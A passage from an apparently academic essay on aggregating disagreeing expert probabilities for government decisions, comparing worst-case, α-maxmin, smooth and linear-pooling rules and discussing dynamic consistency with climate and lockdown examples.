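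If the coin selects Cut, the government still rates Cut at 1 and Hedge at 4, so it will want to ignore the coin and adopt Hedge. It can benefit from the toss only if it binds itself to the result. In the formal model each policy attaches a lottery to each state, so in effect the coin lands after the climate has turned out one way or the other, when it is too late to switch. In practice, a coin can be tossed while there is still time to switch. Scientific news can make a government want to abandon a worst-case plan in much the same way.

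When no coin toss is available, the case against Hedge is that the rule scores Cut using Expert 1's probability and Wait using Expert 2's. No single probability justifies both low scores. A defender of the rule can reply that the government doesn't know which expert is right, and that Hedge is the only policy of the three that no expert rates below 4. Both points are correct. The disagreement is about whether a guarantee across experts is worth more than being best under at least one plausible probability.

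### How two extreme experts can decide

The rule is harder to defend on a large panel. Suppose every member gives severe warming a probability of 0.5. Each member then values Cut and Wait at 5 and Hedge at 4, so the panel unanimously ranks Hedge last. Now add one expert who puts the probability at 0.1, and then another who puts it at 0.9.

| Panel | Minimum for Cut | Minimum for Wait | Minimum for Hedge | Choice |
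|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members at 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | Cut or Wait |
| One more at 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Wait |
| One more at 0.1 and one at 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Hedge |

Two newcomers move the government to a policy that every original member ranks last and neither newcomer ranks first, whether the panel had eight members at 0.5 or eight thousand. The newcomers' opinions don't have to be very extreme, since the effect is the same if one gives any probability below 0.4 and the other any above 0.6. Under the plain unanimity rule, they could only have left policies unranked, so whoever appoints the members has even more power under the worst-case rule.

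Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, make the same point with ten experts. If nine give an event a probability of 0.4 and one gives it 0.1, the belief set runs from 0.1 to 0.4. The set is the same if nine say 0.1 and one says 0.4.

The worst-case rule ignores how many experts hold each view. This is sometimes more reasonable than it sounds. Experts who rely on the same climate model may all be wrong together, so eight thousand of them could provide little more evidence than one. But that possibility is a reason to count experts carefully rather than ignore their number.

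### Softer rules

A government can also give the best case some weight by scoring every policy with the formula of Danan and colleagues and the same α below 1. The lowest expected utility then has weight α and the highest has weight 1 − α. Economists call this *α-maxmin expected utility*, and the idea goes back to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, derive it by replacing Default to Certainty with another axiom. Applied to a panel, this axiom requires the government to rank f at least as high as g if f's lowest and highest expected utilities are each at least as high as g's. They also assume that mixing two policies with the same sure outcome never changes their order. *Objective and subjective rationality and decisions with the best and worst case* (2020) obtains a more general rule, in which the score depends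 on the two extremes but need not be a weighted average of them.

A less cautious government can be hard to distinguish from one whose experts disagree less. At α = 3/4, Cut scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3. A government that used the pure worst-case rule with experts at 0.3 and 0.7 would also score Cut at 3, and in this two-state example it would give every other policy the same score as the first government. Frick and colleagues show that observers generally can't separate α from the belief set using choices alone. A good reason for the panel to publish its probabilities is that observers can then work out how cautious the government is being.

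The α-maxmin rule still ignores everyone between the extremes. To make numbers count, the government can limit the distributions it admits. Crès and colleagues suggest choosing a set Λ of possible weightings of the experts, and taking the worst case over those weightings only:

V(f) = min over λ in Λ of Σᵢ λᵢ · EUᵢ(f),

where λᵢ is the weight on expert i and the weights add up to 1. If Λ contains a single weighting, the government averages the experts' probabilities and maximises expected utility. If Λ contains every possible weighting, this is the original worst-case rule.

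Suppose each of the ten experts must receive a weight between 5% and 15%. If nine experts give a probability of 0.4 and one gives 0.1, the admitted probabilities run from 0.355 to 0.385. If nine give 0.1 and one gives 0.4, they run from 0.115 to 0.145. The two panels now produce different ranges, and the lone dissenter still has some influence. The limits of 5% and 15% are a judgement that somebody has to make and defend.

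Instead of excluding a distribution outright, the government can make it count for less by adding a penalty c(p) to its expected utility:

V(f) = min over p in P of [EUₚ(f) + c(p)].

A higher penalty makes a distribution less likely to determine the minimum. *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions* (Hill, 2012) discusses these *variational preferences* as a generalisation of the worst-case rule, which is the special case with no penalty for any distribution in P. Suppose the large panel with most members at 0.5 uses the penalty 50(p − 0.5)², where p is the probability of severe warming. The penalty for the expert at 0.1 is 8, so Cut scores 1 + 8 = 9 on that expert's view, which no longer sets the minimum. The lowest total is at p = 0.4, where Cut scores 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 and still beats Hedge.

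How much of the belief set to admit might also depend on how important the decision is. In *Confidence, aggregation and decision* (Hill 2026), the belief set grows with the stakes. A government would use only its best-supported probabilities for a minor decision and a wider set for a major one. For a small local trial of Cut, it might consider probabilities from 0.45 to 0.55, and for a national programme the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. Versions of Consistency and Caution also lead to this rule once the panel's ranking depends on the stakes. In this theory, how much confidence a decision requires is a matter of taste, so under the usual division of labour the government decides it, not its advisers.

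Another approach gives up the minimum altogether. In the *smooth* model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, every expert's evaluation counts but low ones count for more:

V(f) = Σᵢ wᵢ · φ(EUᵢ(f)).

Here wᵢ is the weight on expert i, and φ is an increasing function that flattens out, so a gain from 1 to 2 matters more than a gain from 8 to 9. The more sharply φ bends, the closer the rule comes to the worst case. If φ is the logarithm and the two original experts have equal weights, Cut is as good as a sure 3, the square root of 1 × 9, and Hedge is the better choice. If we add eight experts in the middle, at 0.5, and again weight everyone equally, Cut is as good as a sure 4.5 or so, which makes it better than Hedge.

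Stanca (2021), in *Smooth aggregation of Bayesian experts*, shows that a rule of this general form is compatible with unanimity. He keeps the Pareto condition for experts who maximise expected utility and adds two axioms. One relates society's preferences to the experts' preferences, and the other expresses aversion to *ambiguity*, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities are right.

The smooth rule requires the government to choose both the weights and φ, and φ depends on the utility scale. Adding 4 to every number in the payoff table should change nothing, but with the logarithm and the original two experts, it makes Cut as good as a sure 8.06, slightly better than Hedge's 8. The government would have to adjust φ whenever it moved the zero point. The worst-case and α-maxmin rules don't have this problem, since adding 4 to every utility adds 4 to every score. If the government fixes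 its utility scale in advance, the smooth rule still seems the better choice for a large panel, because a few experts with extreme views can't determine the decision.

### When the experts are cautious too

So far each expert has supplied a single probability. Crès and colleagues point out that if scientific caution can justify a government's using a set of probabilities, it can justify an expert's doing so too. Standard statistical methods often produce a range, and reducing it to one number would discard the confidence attached to the range.

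Suppose, then, that Expert 1 puts the probability of severe warming between 0.1 and 0.2, Expert 2 puts it between 0.8 and 0.9, and both use the worst-case rule. Write Jᵢ(f) for expert i's lowest expected utility from f. Expert 1 rates Cut at 1 and Wait at 8, Expert 2 rates Cut at 8 and Wait at 1, and both rate Hedge at 4. The government can combine these ratings with the same set of weightings as before:

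J₀(f) = min over λ in Λ of Σᵢ λᵢ · Jᵢ(f).

If the experts have equal weights, Cut and Wait each score 4.5 and beat Hedge. If each expert's weight can vary between 0.3 and 0.7, the worst-case score for both Cut and Wait falls to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.1, which is lower than Hedge's.

The government doesn't need to ask for the experts' full ranges. Crès and colleagues prove that combining the ranges using every weighting in Λ and then applying the worst-case rule would give the same scores. In the example, the lowest combined probability of severe warming is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31, which again gives Cut a score of 3.1. One can read Λ either as a set of weights for averaging opinions or as a set of probabilities about which expert is right.

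The Pareto condition alone doesn't justify this method. Suppose one expert considers severe warming at least as likely as mild warming, and the other considers it at most as likely. The only probability both allow is 0.5. A government that used this probability would rate Cut and Wait at 5 each, although each expert rates one of them at 5 and the other at 0. The government would never violate a unanimous preference, but it would turn two uncertain opinions into a confident one. Crès and colleagues describe this as "an optimistic mix of the pessimistic views of the experts".

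To rule it out, they introduce *Expert Uncertainty Aversion*. If every expert rates f at least as high as some weighted average of their own ratings of other policies, the government must rate f at least as high as the same weighted average of its own ratings. In the example, each expert's ratings of Cut and Wait average 2.5, and each rates Hedge at 4. The government's ratings of Cut and Wait average 5, but it rates Hedge at 4, so it violates the condition.

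The condition works in only one direction. In the original example, where each expert had a single probability, both experts' ratings of Cut and Wait averaged 5. If Hedge were worth 4.9, both experts would rate it below that average, but the government could still rate it above the average of its own ratings, which is 1. The government's average is lower because it doesn't know whom to trust, so it lowers its ratings of Cut and Wait separately. The paper's main theorem is that a government which itself uses the worst-case rule, and shares the experts' utilities, satisfies Expert Uncertainty Aversion exactly when its ratings come from some closed, convex set of weightings Λ.

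Hill (2012) derives the same formula without that condition. Crès and colleagues consider one fixed collection of opinions, whereas Hill looks for a method that a government could apply to any opinions its experts might hold. He requires the method to satisfy the Pareto condition and *weak independence*, meaning that the government's rating of a policy depends only on how the experts rate that policy. If the experts' ratings of Cut stay the same while their other opinions change, the government's rating of Cut must also stay the same. Among methods that turn the experts' worst-case preferences into a worst-case preference for the government, only the set-of-weights rule meets both requirements, and the set Λ is then unique.

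The result holds only when there are at least three states, so it doesn't cover the running example, which has two. With two states, a government could also take the midpoint between the experts' highest and lowest ratings. This rule meets both of Hill's requirements and still amounts to a worst-case rule, but with three or more experts no fixed set of weightings reproduces it. Real climate policy involves far more than two states, so the exception matters little in practice.

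Hill takes his theorem as an argument for the set-of-weights rule, because the theorem does not rely on the government's feelings about uncertain expertise. How convincing the argument is depends on weak independence. That condition seems natural, but together with the Pareto condition it makes the government treat two policies alike whenever each expert rates them the same, whatever the policies are about. An oceanographer and an economist on the same panel would therefore each keep the same range of weights whether a choice depended mainly on sea levels or on building costs.

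## How new information can reverse the panel's choice

So far the panel has given its probabilities once and the government has chosen once. But research goes on after a decision, and a government often knows which question the next study should settle. Bastianello and colleagues show that a government using the worst-case rule may then choose a policy even though it can work out beforehand that it will want to drop that policy when the study comes out.

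### The climate-sensitivity example

Suppose equilibrium climate sensitivity may be low, medium or high. Every expert gives low sensitivity a probability of 1/3. They disagree about how to split the other 2/3 between medium and high, and their opinions cover every possible split. The government can choose between two policies:

| Policy | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 0 | 10 |
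| g | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The structure comes from a problem Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 about bets on an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Each policy yields either 10 or nothing, so we only need to compare their chances of yielding 10.

Policy g succeeds if sensitivity is medium or high, which every expert gives a probability of 2/3. Policy f succeeds unless sensitivity is medium, so its probability of success ranges from 1/3 to 1 across experts. Under the worst-case rule, the government compares the lowest probability for each policy, 2/3 for g and 1/3 for f, and chooses g.

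Now suppose a study due next year will report whether sensitivity is high, and nothing else. If it is high, both policies pay 10 and the government is indifferent. If it isn't, the experts have to revise their probabilities. By Bayes' rule, an expert who gave medium sensitivity a probability of m now gives low sensitivity a probability of

P(low | not high) = (1/3) / (1/3 + m).

*Full Bayesian updating* of a panel means applying this rule to each expert separately and keeping all of them. Here are the two most extreme experts and one in the middle:

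| Expert | Probability of medium | f today | g today | f after "not high" | g after "not high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

After the news "not high", the minimum for f is still 1/3, but the minimum for g has fallen to 0, so the government now prefers f.

The government could have foreseen this. Whatever the study reports, it will then rate f at least as high as g, and in one case higher, yet today it chooses g. Suppose f is already in force and each change of policy reduces utility by 1 unit. The government still replaces f with g, because g's minimum is more than 3 units higher. If sensitivity turns out to be high, its utility is 9 instead of the 10 it would have had under f. If not, it switches back to f, loses another unit, and ends up 2 units worse off than if it had kept f. It is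 worse off in every state, so every expert would have advised against this sequence of moves.

*Dynamic consistency* rules out such reversals. For any event E that the news might reveal, it requires that

f ≿ g after learning E, if and only if f_E g ≿ g today,

where f_E g is the plan to follow f if E happens and g otherwise. In the example, the plan "f if sensitivity is not high, g if it is" has exactly the same outcomes as f, because the two policies coincide when sensitivity is high. A government that will prefer f after "not high" should therefore prefer f now.

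Expert B gives high sensitivity a probability of zero, so B can't apply Bayes' rule if the study reports that sensitivity is high. In the version published in 2022, Bastianello and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the probability of medium sensitivity to between 1/6 and 1/2. Policy g then leads by 2/3 to 1/2 before the study, and f leads by 2/5 to 1/3 if the study reports "not high". The reversal therefore doesn't require any expert to be certain.

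### No expert changes sides

After the news, Expert A in the table still prefers f, Expert B still prefers g, and the expert in the middle is still indifferent. Experts who maximize expected utility and update by Bayes' rule will always keep their preferences here, because the policies differ only if sensitivity isn't high. Learning that it isn't high makes the difference between the policies larger but can't change its sign.

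The unanimity rule is also dynamically consistent. It leaves f and g unranked both before the news and after "not high". Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2008), in *Revealed ambiguity and its consequences*, link dynamic consistency to Bayesian updating. For a unanimity ranking, updating expert by expert is the only method that satisfies both dynamic consistency and *consequentialism*, which requires ignoring what a policy would have done in states that can no longer occur.

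So the reversal comes from taking the minimum. Before the news, g looks safe because any expert who thinks medium sensitivity unlikely must think high sensitivity likely, and g succeeds in both cases. Once the panel learns that sensitivity is not high, g can succeed only if it is medium, and expert A, who gave no reason to reject g before, is now certain that it will fail.

### Rectangular belief sets

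The worst-case rule doesn't always have this problem. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) proves that a decision-maker who uses the rule at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if the belief set is *rectangular* and each distribution in it is updated by Bayes' rule. A rectangular set contains every distribution made by combining one expert's probabilities for the news with updated probabilities from any expert, possibly a different one for each piece of news.

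Rectangularity matters because it allows the government to work backwards. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the possible pieces of news. The government can first find each policy's worst score after each piece of news, and then take the worst case over the probabilities of the news:

V(f) = min over p₀ in P of Σᵢ p₀(Eᵢ) · [min over pᵢ in P of EUₚᵢ(f | Eᵢ)].

A policy's score today then depends only on its scores tomorrow. If f will score at least as well as g after every piece of news, f also scores at least as well today. On a rectangular set, this backward calculation gives the same answer as the ordinary worst-case rule, because the set already contains every mixture of experts the calculation uses.

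The panel in the example is not rectangular. All its members agree on one equation:

P(not high) × P(low | not high) = 1/3.

Expert A fills in the left side with 1/3 × 1, and Expert B with 1 × 1/3. If we take the first number from one expert and the second from the other, the product is no longer 1/3, so the combination doesn't match any expert on the panel.

Rectangular sets are more natural when people form their beliefs one step at a time. Epstein and Schneider describe a quantity that goes up or down by one in each period. The decision-maker has only a range for the probability that the next move is up, and the range is the same whatever happened before. She can combine one end of the range today with the other end tomorrow without contradicting her beliefs. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that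 the smooth rule, though softer, also needs a condition similar to rectangularity.

### Adding the missing experts

If the panel isn't rectangular, the government can add distributions until it is. Bastianello and colleagues derive this repair from requirements on how the enlarged panel's unanimous ranking relates to the original one:

- *Prudence*: the enlarged panel may rank f at least as high as g only if the original panel does. In practice, this means adding experts and dismissing nobody.
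- *Ex-Ante Coherence*: the enlarged panel keeps the original rankings of policies whose outcomes depend only on the news.
- *Ex-Post Coherence*: after each piece of news, the enlarged panel keeps every ranking that the updated original panel would have.

The published version makes Prudence part of the definition of a "reassessment". It also corrects Ex-Ante Coherence, which previously covered only bets on one piece of news at a time. The old and new conditions have the same effect here because there are only two possible findings.

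Several enlarged panels may satisfy these requirements, and Bastianello and colleagues choose the one with the least complete ranking, which means adding as many experts as the requirements allow. They prove that the resulting belief set is the *rectangular hull* of the original one:

r(P) = { Σᵢ p₀(Eᵢ) · pᵢ(· | Eᵢ) : p₀, p₁, …, pₙ in P }.

Each member of this set uses one expert's probabilities for the news, p₀. For each piece of news Eᵢ, it takes any expert's updated probabilities, pᵢ, and weights them by p₀(Eᵢ). Every possible choice of experts gives a member of the set. In the example, the four combinations of Experts A and B are enough to find every minimum. The last column is for policy h, which yields 10 only if sensitivity is low.

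| Chance of "not high" from | Beliefs after "not high" from | Low | Medium | High | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A | B | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/3 | 7/9 | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| B | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | B | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first and last rows show the original Experts A and B, and the middle two show new experts. The minimum is now 1/3 for policy f and 0 for g, so the government chooses f today and still wants it after the study. In the published version, f wins by 1/2 to 4/9.

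Adding only some of the new experts may not reverse the government's choice. If the government added the expert in the second row but not the one in the third, all the requirements would hold, but the minimum for g would still be 2/3, so the government would still choose g.

The new experts matter only before the news arrives, because after "high" or "not high" the enlarged panel has exactly the same range of opinions as the original one. Adding them therefore makes today's choice fit the worst-case rule's choice tomorrow, without changing tomorrow's choice. The completion theorem from 2010 then implies that the government must use the worst-case rule on the enlarged panel if it wants to keep Consistency and Default to Certainty.

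### When the enlarged panel overrules everyone

Bastianello and colleagues also compare g with h, the bet on low sensitivity alone. Every original expert gives g a 2/3 chance of paying and h a 1/3 chance, so the panel unanimously prefers g. On the enlarged panel, the lowest chance of paying that any expert gives is 1/9 for h and 0 for g, so the government chooses h.

The worst-case rule still respects every unanimous preference of the enlarged panel, but some members of that panel are hypothetical experts, and they also have vetoes. The hypothetical expert in the third row is certain that sensitivity is low, although the original experts all gave this a probability of 1/3. This expert combines Expert B's certainty that sensitivity isn't high with Expert A's certainty that it isn't medium.

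In the published version, this example becomes a decision about a lockdown. An unknown virus may be extremely deadly, a false alarm or a seasonal flu. Epidemiologists agree that it is deadly with probability 1/3, but their probabilities of a false alarm range from 1/90 to 59/90. The government wants to be popular, and will be if it locks down against a deadly virus or stays open in either of the other cases. All the epidemiologists therefore favour staying open, because it gives a 2/3 chance of popularity, against 1/3 for a lockdown. If the government expects to learn whether the virus is flu, the enlarged panel's worst-case chance of popularity is about 0.12 for a lockdown and 0.04 for staying open, so the government locks down.

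This second reversal happens only if the experts disagree very widely. If the probability of medium sensitivity ranges only from 1/6 to 1/2, as in the published climate example, the enlarged panel still prefers g to h, by 4/9 to 1/5. If it ranges from m to 2/3 − m, the enlarged panel overrules the original one only when m is below about 0.035. So at least one expert must consider medium sensitivity almost impossible, and another must think the same of high sensitivity.

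Even then, it is unclear when the government should act on the new ranking. If it can change policy after the study, it doesn't have to choose permanently between g and h. It can plan to follow g if sensitivity is high and h otherwise. That plan is f, which succeeds whenever h does and also when sensitivity is high. In the lockdown example, the government would wait for the result and lock down only if the virus wasn't flu. If the government can't change policy later, the study won't affect what it does, and merely expecting a study seems a poor reason to reject unanimous advice. Dynamic consistency doesn't require the reversal for this pair alone, because g will be the better policy if the study reports "high". The reversal is a side effect of making the worst-case rule consistent for every pair at once.

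Epstein and Schneider suggest a way to defend the added distributions. They distinguish the set of probabilities a decision-maker considers possible from the set she uses to evaluate her options, which may also reflect her reasoning about later choices. On this reading, the third row is a step in the backward calculation and not anybody's forecast. That makes the row less absurd but removes the reason for giving it a veto. A minister could hardly tell the public that the experts were divided between g and h when every real expert preferred g.

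The list of constructed experts can also become very long. With ten experts and a study that has five possible findings, the formula requires six choices among ten people, which gives up to a million combinations. The backward calculation gives the same minimum without going through them one by one, but the government would still struggle to explain whose opinion decided the matter.

### The choice depends on which news is expected

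Epstein and Schneider point out that a set may be rectangular for one kind of news and not for another. Suppose the study will report whether sensitivity is *low*. The original panel is already rectangular for this news, because every expert gives "low" the same probability, so the government adds no experts and chooses g. After "low" it will prefer f, and after "not low" it will prefer g, which is then certain to pay. Because it will not prefer the same policy after both findings, the government could not have foreseen a reversal.

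The same experts with the same opinions therefore lead the government to choose f before one study and g before another. If the study will reveal either the exact state or nothing, the panel again needs no additions and the government chooses g. An official who decides which study to commission first can influence today's policy without producing any evidence. That seems a serious weakness in a procedure meant to make a government's choices easier to defend.

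Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, thinks that the usual argument against the worst-case rule assumes too much about the news. If the government thinks the study could be inconclusive, it would prefer f after "not high" but still prefer g after learning nothing, so either choice today would fit its preferences in at least one case it had planned for. Hill also proves that if a worst-case decision-maker is dynamically consistent and expects to learn exactly whether sensitivity is high, her beliefs must already be rectangular. If she prefers g today, she must expect some other kind of news.

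This is a good answer for one person whose belief set describes her own attitudes, but it is less helpful for a panel. The experts gave their probabilities without thinking about next year's study, and announcing the study gives them no reason to change them. Even if the government knows exactly what the study will report, the panel may not be rectangular. Hill's argument does show that the government shouldn't enlarge the panel unless it is confident about the list of possible findings.

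The worst-case rule can also require a government to refuse free research. Suppose the government can't bind itself and is offered the study on high sensitivity for free. Without the study, it keeps g, which has a minimum of 2/3. With the study, it will end up with f or something equally good, which has a minimum of only 1/3 today, so it should refuse the study. Critics often treat such refusals as proof that the rule is irrational. Hill replies that a consistent decision-maker turns down information only when it would interfere with other information she expected to get, so that it isn't really free. But Hill is assuming that her present beliefs already reflect the news she expects, which isn't true of a panel's unrevised probabilities.

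### Accepting the reversal

Some theorists would rather give up part of dynamic consistency than change the panel. Ghirardato and colleagues think it reasonable to prefer g now but h after learning "not high", because h then seems the less ambiguous bet. They conclude that "rankings of acts unaffected by ambiguity should be dynamically consistent", but don't extend the requirement to other rankings. For a panel, this suggests requiring dynamic consistency only for unanimous rankings, which updating each expert separately is enough to ensure.

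Faro and Lefort (2019), in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*, extend this approach to what the government should do after the news by adapting the two conditions from the 2010 theorem. If every expert today rates the plan "f if E happens, g otherwise" at least as high as g, the government must rate f at least as high as g after learning E. If any expert today rates the plan "f if E happens, a sure outcome x otherwise" below x, the government must choose x over f after learning E. Given some standard assumptions, these conditions hold exactly when the government updates each expert's probabilities by Bayes' rule and then judges each policy by the worst case among the experts.

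In their view, a government that chooses without unanimous support is making a forced choice. It never claimed to have shown that g was better than f, so changing its mind does not contradict anything it could prove. They also consider rectangularity too demanding, because it rules out the preference for known odds that the worst-case rule was supposed to allow.

That defence is convincing for a single choice, but it doesn't justify paying twice to move from f to g and back. No expert approved of that sequence, and the government still loses money even if we call each step a forced choice. It can avoid the loss by predicting its own behaviour, without adding invented experts to the panel. It knows that it will abandon g after "not high", so choosing g today means getting f at a higher price, and it should keep f from the start. The enlarged panel also recommends keeping f, but a government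 that plans ahead can still follow its real experts when they unanimously prefer g to h and no later change is possible.

Many people don't behave consistently in such problems. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, asked people to choose between bets on an Ellsberg urn before and after a signal. Most participants who disliked unknown odds violated dynamic consistency, consequentialism or both. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* (2021), another experiment, rejects Bayesian updating for more than half of its participants. It sorts those who depart from expected utility into three types: *naive* people don't foresee that they will change their minds, *sophisticated* people plan around it, and *resolute* people stick to their original plan. These results describe individuals in a laboratory and don't show which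 type a government should imitate, but they suggest that a government shouldn't assume it will foresee and plan around its own changes of mind without deliberate effort.

### Sticking to the original plan

A resolute government would choose g and keep it whatever the study reported. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, show how to fit this into the worst-case rule. They apply Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, selected so that the policy chosen earlier is still the best available. Suppose the government has chosen g and then learns that sensitivity isn't high. It could keep only the experts who now give low sensitivity a probability of at most 1/2. The minimum for g is then 1/2 and the minimum for f is 1/3, so the government stays with g.

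This method works for any belief set and doesn't require imaginary experts. However, which experts count after the news depends on what the government chose beforehand, and sometimes on what other options it had. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that the worst-case rule can't be dynamically consistent for every belief set without some dependence of this kind. The government's past choices therefore affect what it does next, as they do under the policy of never accepting anything worse than an option already refused.

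The selection is also awkward in public. The government stops listening to Expert A because, after "not high", Expert A is certain that g will achieve nothing. It would be more honest to admit that Expert A is still on the panel and that the government has decided to keep its promise anyway, perhaps by putting g into a law that is hard to repeal.

The panel can't settle by unanimity whether to pass such a law. If the government binds itself, it gets g, and if it stays free to change its mind, it gets the outcomes of f. Expert A gives f a chance of 1 and g a chance of 2/3, so A would rather keep the government free. Expert B gives f a chance of only 1/3 and would vote for the law.

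## Averaging probabilities and voting on policies

A real committee that failed to reach unanimity would probably average its members' probabilities or take a vote, either of which is simpler than adding imaginary experts to a worst-case rule. An average always produces a ranking, and a vote between two policies always produces a winner if the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent. Suppose, as before, that the experts all accept the government's utilities and disagree only about probabilities.

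### Linear pooling

The most familiar average is *linear pooling*. Expert i receives a weight wᵢ, no weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. The panel's probability for an event A is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A).

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives the example of three climate experts who put the probability of more than one degree of warming in the next twenty years at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, their average is 0.5. In the running example, the equally weighted average of 0.1 and 0.9 is also 0.5, so Cut and Wait each score 5 and Hedge scores 4.

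Linear pooling preserves every unanimous preference because a preference that all the experts share also holds for every weighted average of their opinions, as in the sea-wall example. Conversely, a government that wants a single probability distribution and never wants to overrule a unanimous preference between policies has to use some weighted average of its experts' opinions. *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (2022) reports that Philippe Mongin proved a version of this in 1995 for judgements about which of two events is more likely.

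The average hides how much the experts disagree. Two experts who both say 0.5 have the same average as two who say 0.1 and 0.9. A minister who sees only the average can't tell these panels apart, but the worst-case rule picks Hedge for the divided panel and ranks it last for the one that agrees.

### Choosing the weights

In the running example, the experts' weights determine which policy is chosen. If Expert 1 has weight w, the pooled probability of severe warming is 0.9 − 0.8w, and Cut beats Wait exactly when w is below 1/2. So a committee that couldn't agree about the climate now has to agree about who is the better climate scientist, and a minister who favours Wait has a reason to say it is Expert 1.

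Equal weights avoid that argument but make the result depend on who is on the panel. Suppose a colleague of Expert 1 joins, runs the same climate model and also says 0.1. The pooled probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.37, and Wait now beats Cut by 6.3 to 3.7, even though the panel has no new evidence about the climate.

Dietrich and List explain that giving each expert more weight on his or her own subject can produce numbers that aren't probabilities. Say the sea may rise quickly because of melting ice, rise quickly because of warming water, or rise slowly. An ice specialist gives these states probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and an ocean specialist gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If the government takes the first number from the ice specialist and the second from the ocean specialist, those two alone add up to 1.2.

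In the early 1980s, János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and separately Kevin McConway, proved that when there are more than two states, linear pooling with the same weights for every event is the only rule that meets two conditions. The first is that the panel's probability for each event depends only on the probabilities the experts give that event. The second is that the panel adopts any distribution on which all its members agree. The first condition has a practical advantage, because it stops an official from changing the panel's probability of a flood by adding a question about drought.

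*Consensus group decision making under model uncertainty* (Koundouri, Papayiannis and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme for environmental policy that relies partly on negotiation. Members repeatedly move their views towards those of the people they interact with, and a mediator then proposes a general average and checks whether the group accepts it. This could make the final number easier to accept, but stubborn or well-connected members may influence it more than members who are right.

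Once the weights are set, no single expert can move the result very far. On a panel of ten with equal weights, an expert who changes their probability from 0.5 to 0 lowers the pooled probability by only 0.05. The two newcomers at 0.1 and 0.9, who switched a large panel to Hedge under the worst-case rule, would leave its average at 0.5.

### Evidence before or after the average

Another problem with linear pooling is that the result depends on whether the government averages the experts' probabilities before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a new temperature record is four times as likely if warming will be severe as if it will be mild. By Bayes' rule, each expert multiplies the odds of severe warming by four. Expert 1 goes from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 0.31, and Expert 2 goes from 9:1 to 36:1, or about 0.97. The average of these is 0.64. If the government averages first,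 it starts from 0.5, and the same evidence raises that to 0.80.

| | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Expert 2 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Experts update, then the government averages | – | 0.64 |
| Government averages, then updates | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The gap can change the decision. If Hedge were worth 7, the government would choose Hedge at a probability of 0.64, because Cut would score only 6.4, but it would choose Cut at 0.80, because Cut would score 8. An official could therefore get Cut by holding the new record back until the experts have reported, or Hedge by circulating it early. Norman Dalkey pointed out in 1975 that linear pooling and updating don't commute. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew 2017) lists this as the first argument against linear pooling.

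It is not clear that this is a defect, because we can also use the evidence to judge the experts. Up to a common factor, Expert 1 had given it a probability of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, and Expert 2 had given it 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, almost three times as much. If we weight the experts in proportion to these numbers, at 26% and 74%, the average of their updated opinions is 0.26 × 0.31 + 0.74 × 0.97 = 0.80. Averaging before updating is therefore equivalent to updating first and then giving more weight to the expert who forecast better.

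Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, defends that shift with an example about a disease. Alice gives probability 0.9 to no outbreak and 0.1 to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. They then learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice becomes certain that it is mild, while Bob remains certain that it is severe. Averaging these new opinions gives mild and severe outbreaks probability 1/2 each, whereas averaging the original opinions and then updating gives a mild outbreak only 1/11. Yang thinks the second answer can be more reasonable, since Alice hardly expected an outbreak.

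Yang also proves that requiring commutation is restrictive for methods that turn the experts' distributions into a complete ranking of policies and meet two conditions. Such a method never ranks f below g when every expert rates f at least as high as g, and it never rates a policy lower when every expert has come to rate that policy higher or the same. With at least four states, it commutes with updating only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that it follows the same expert whatever the others think.

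Linear pooling satisfies the weaker requirement that updating and aggregation commute when all the experts gave the news the same probability beforehand, so that the news favours none of them. Yang shows that, under the same two conditions, linear pooling with fixed weights is the only method that does so. In the climate-sensitivity example, every expert gives low sensitivity a probability of 1/3, so if a study reports only whether sensitivity is low, averaging before or after updating gives the same result.

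If the government is cautious, even this may be too demanding. Someone who sees only the experts' updated opinions doesn't know what they would have concluded from the opposite finding, and so can't tell whether they took the evidence seriously. Yang allows a cautious government to rate policies lower for that reason. This allowance, together with a further weakening of commutation, leads back to the rule of Crès and colleagues, which takes the worst case over a set of weightings.

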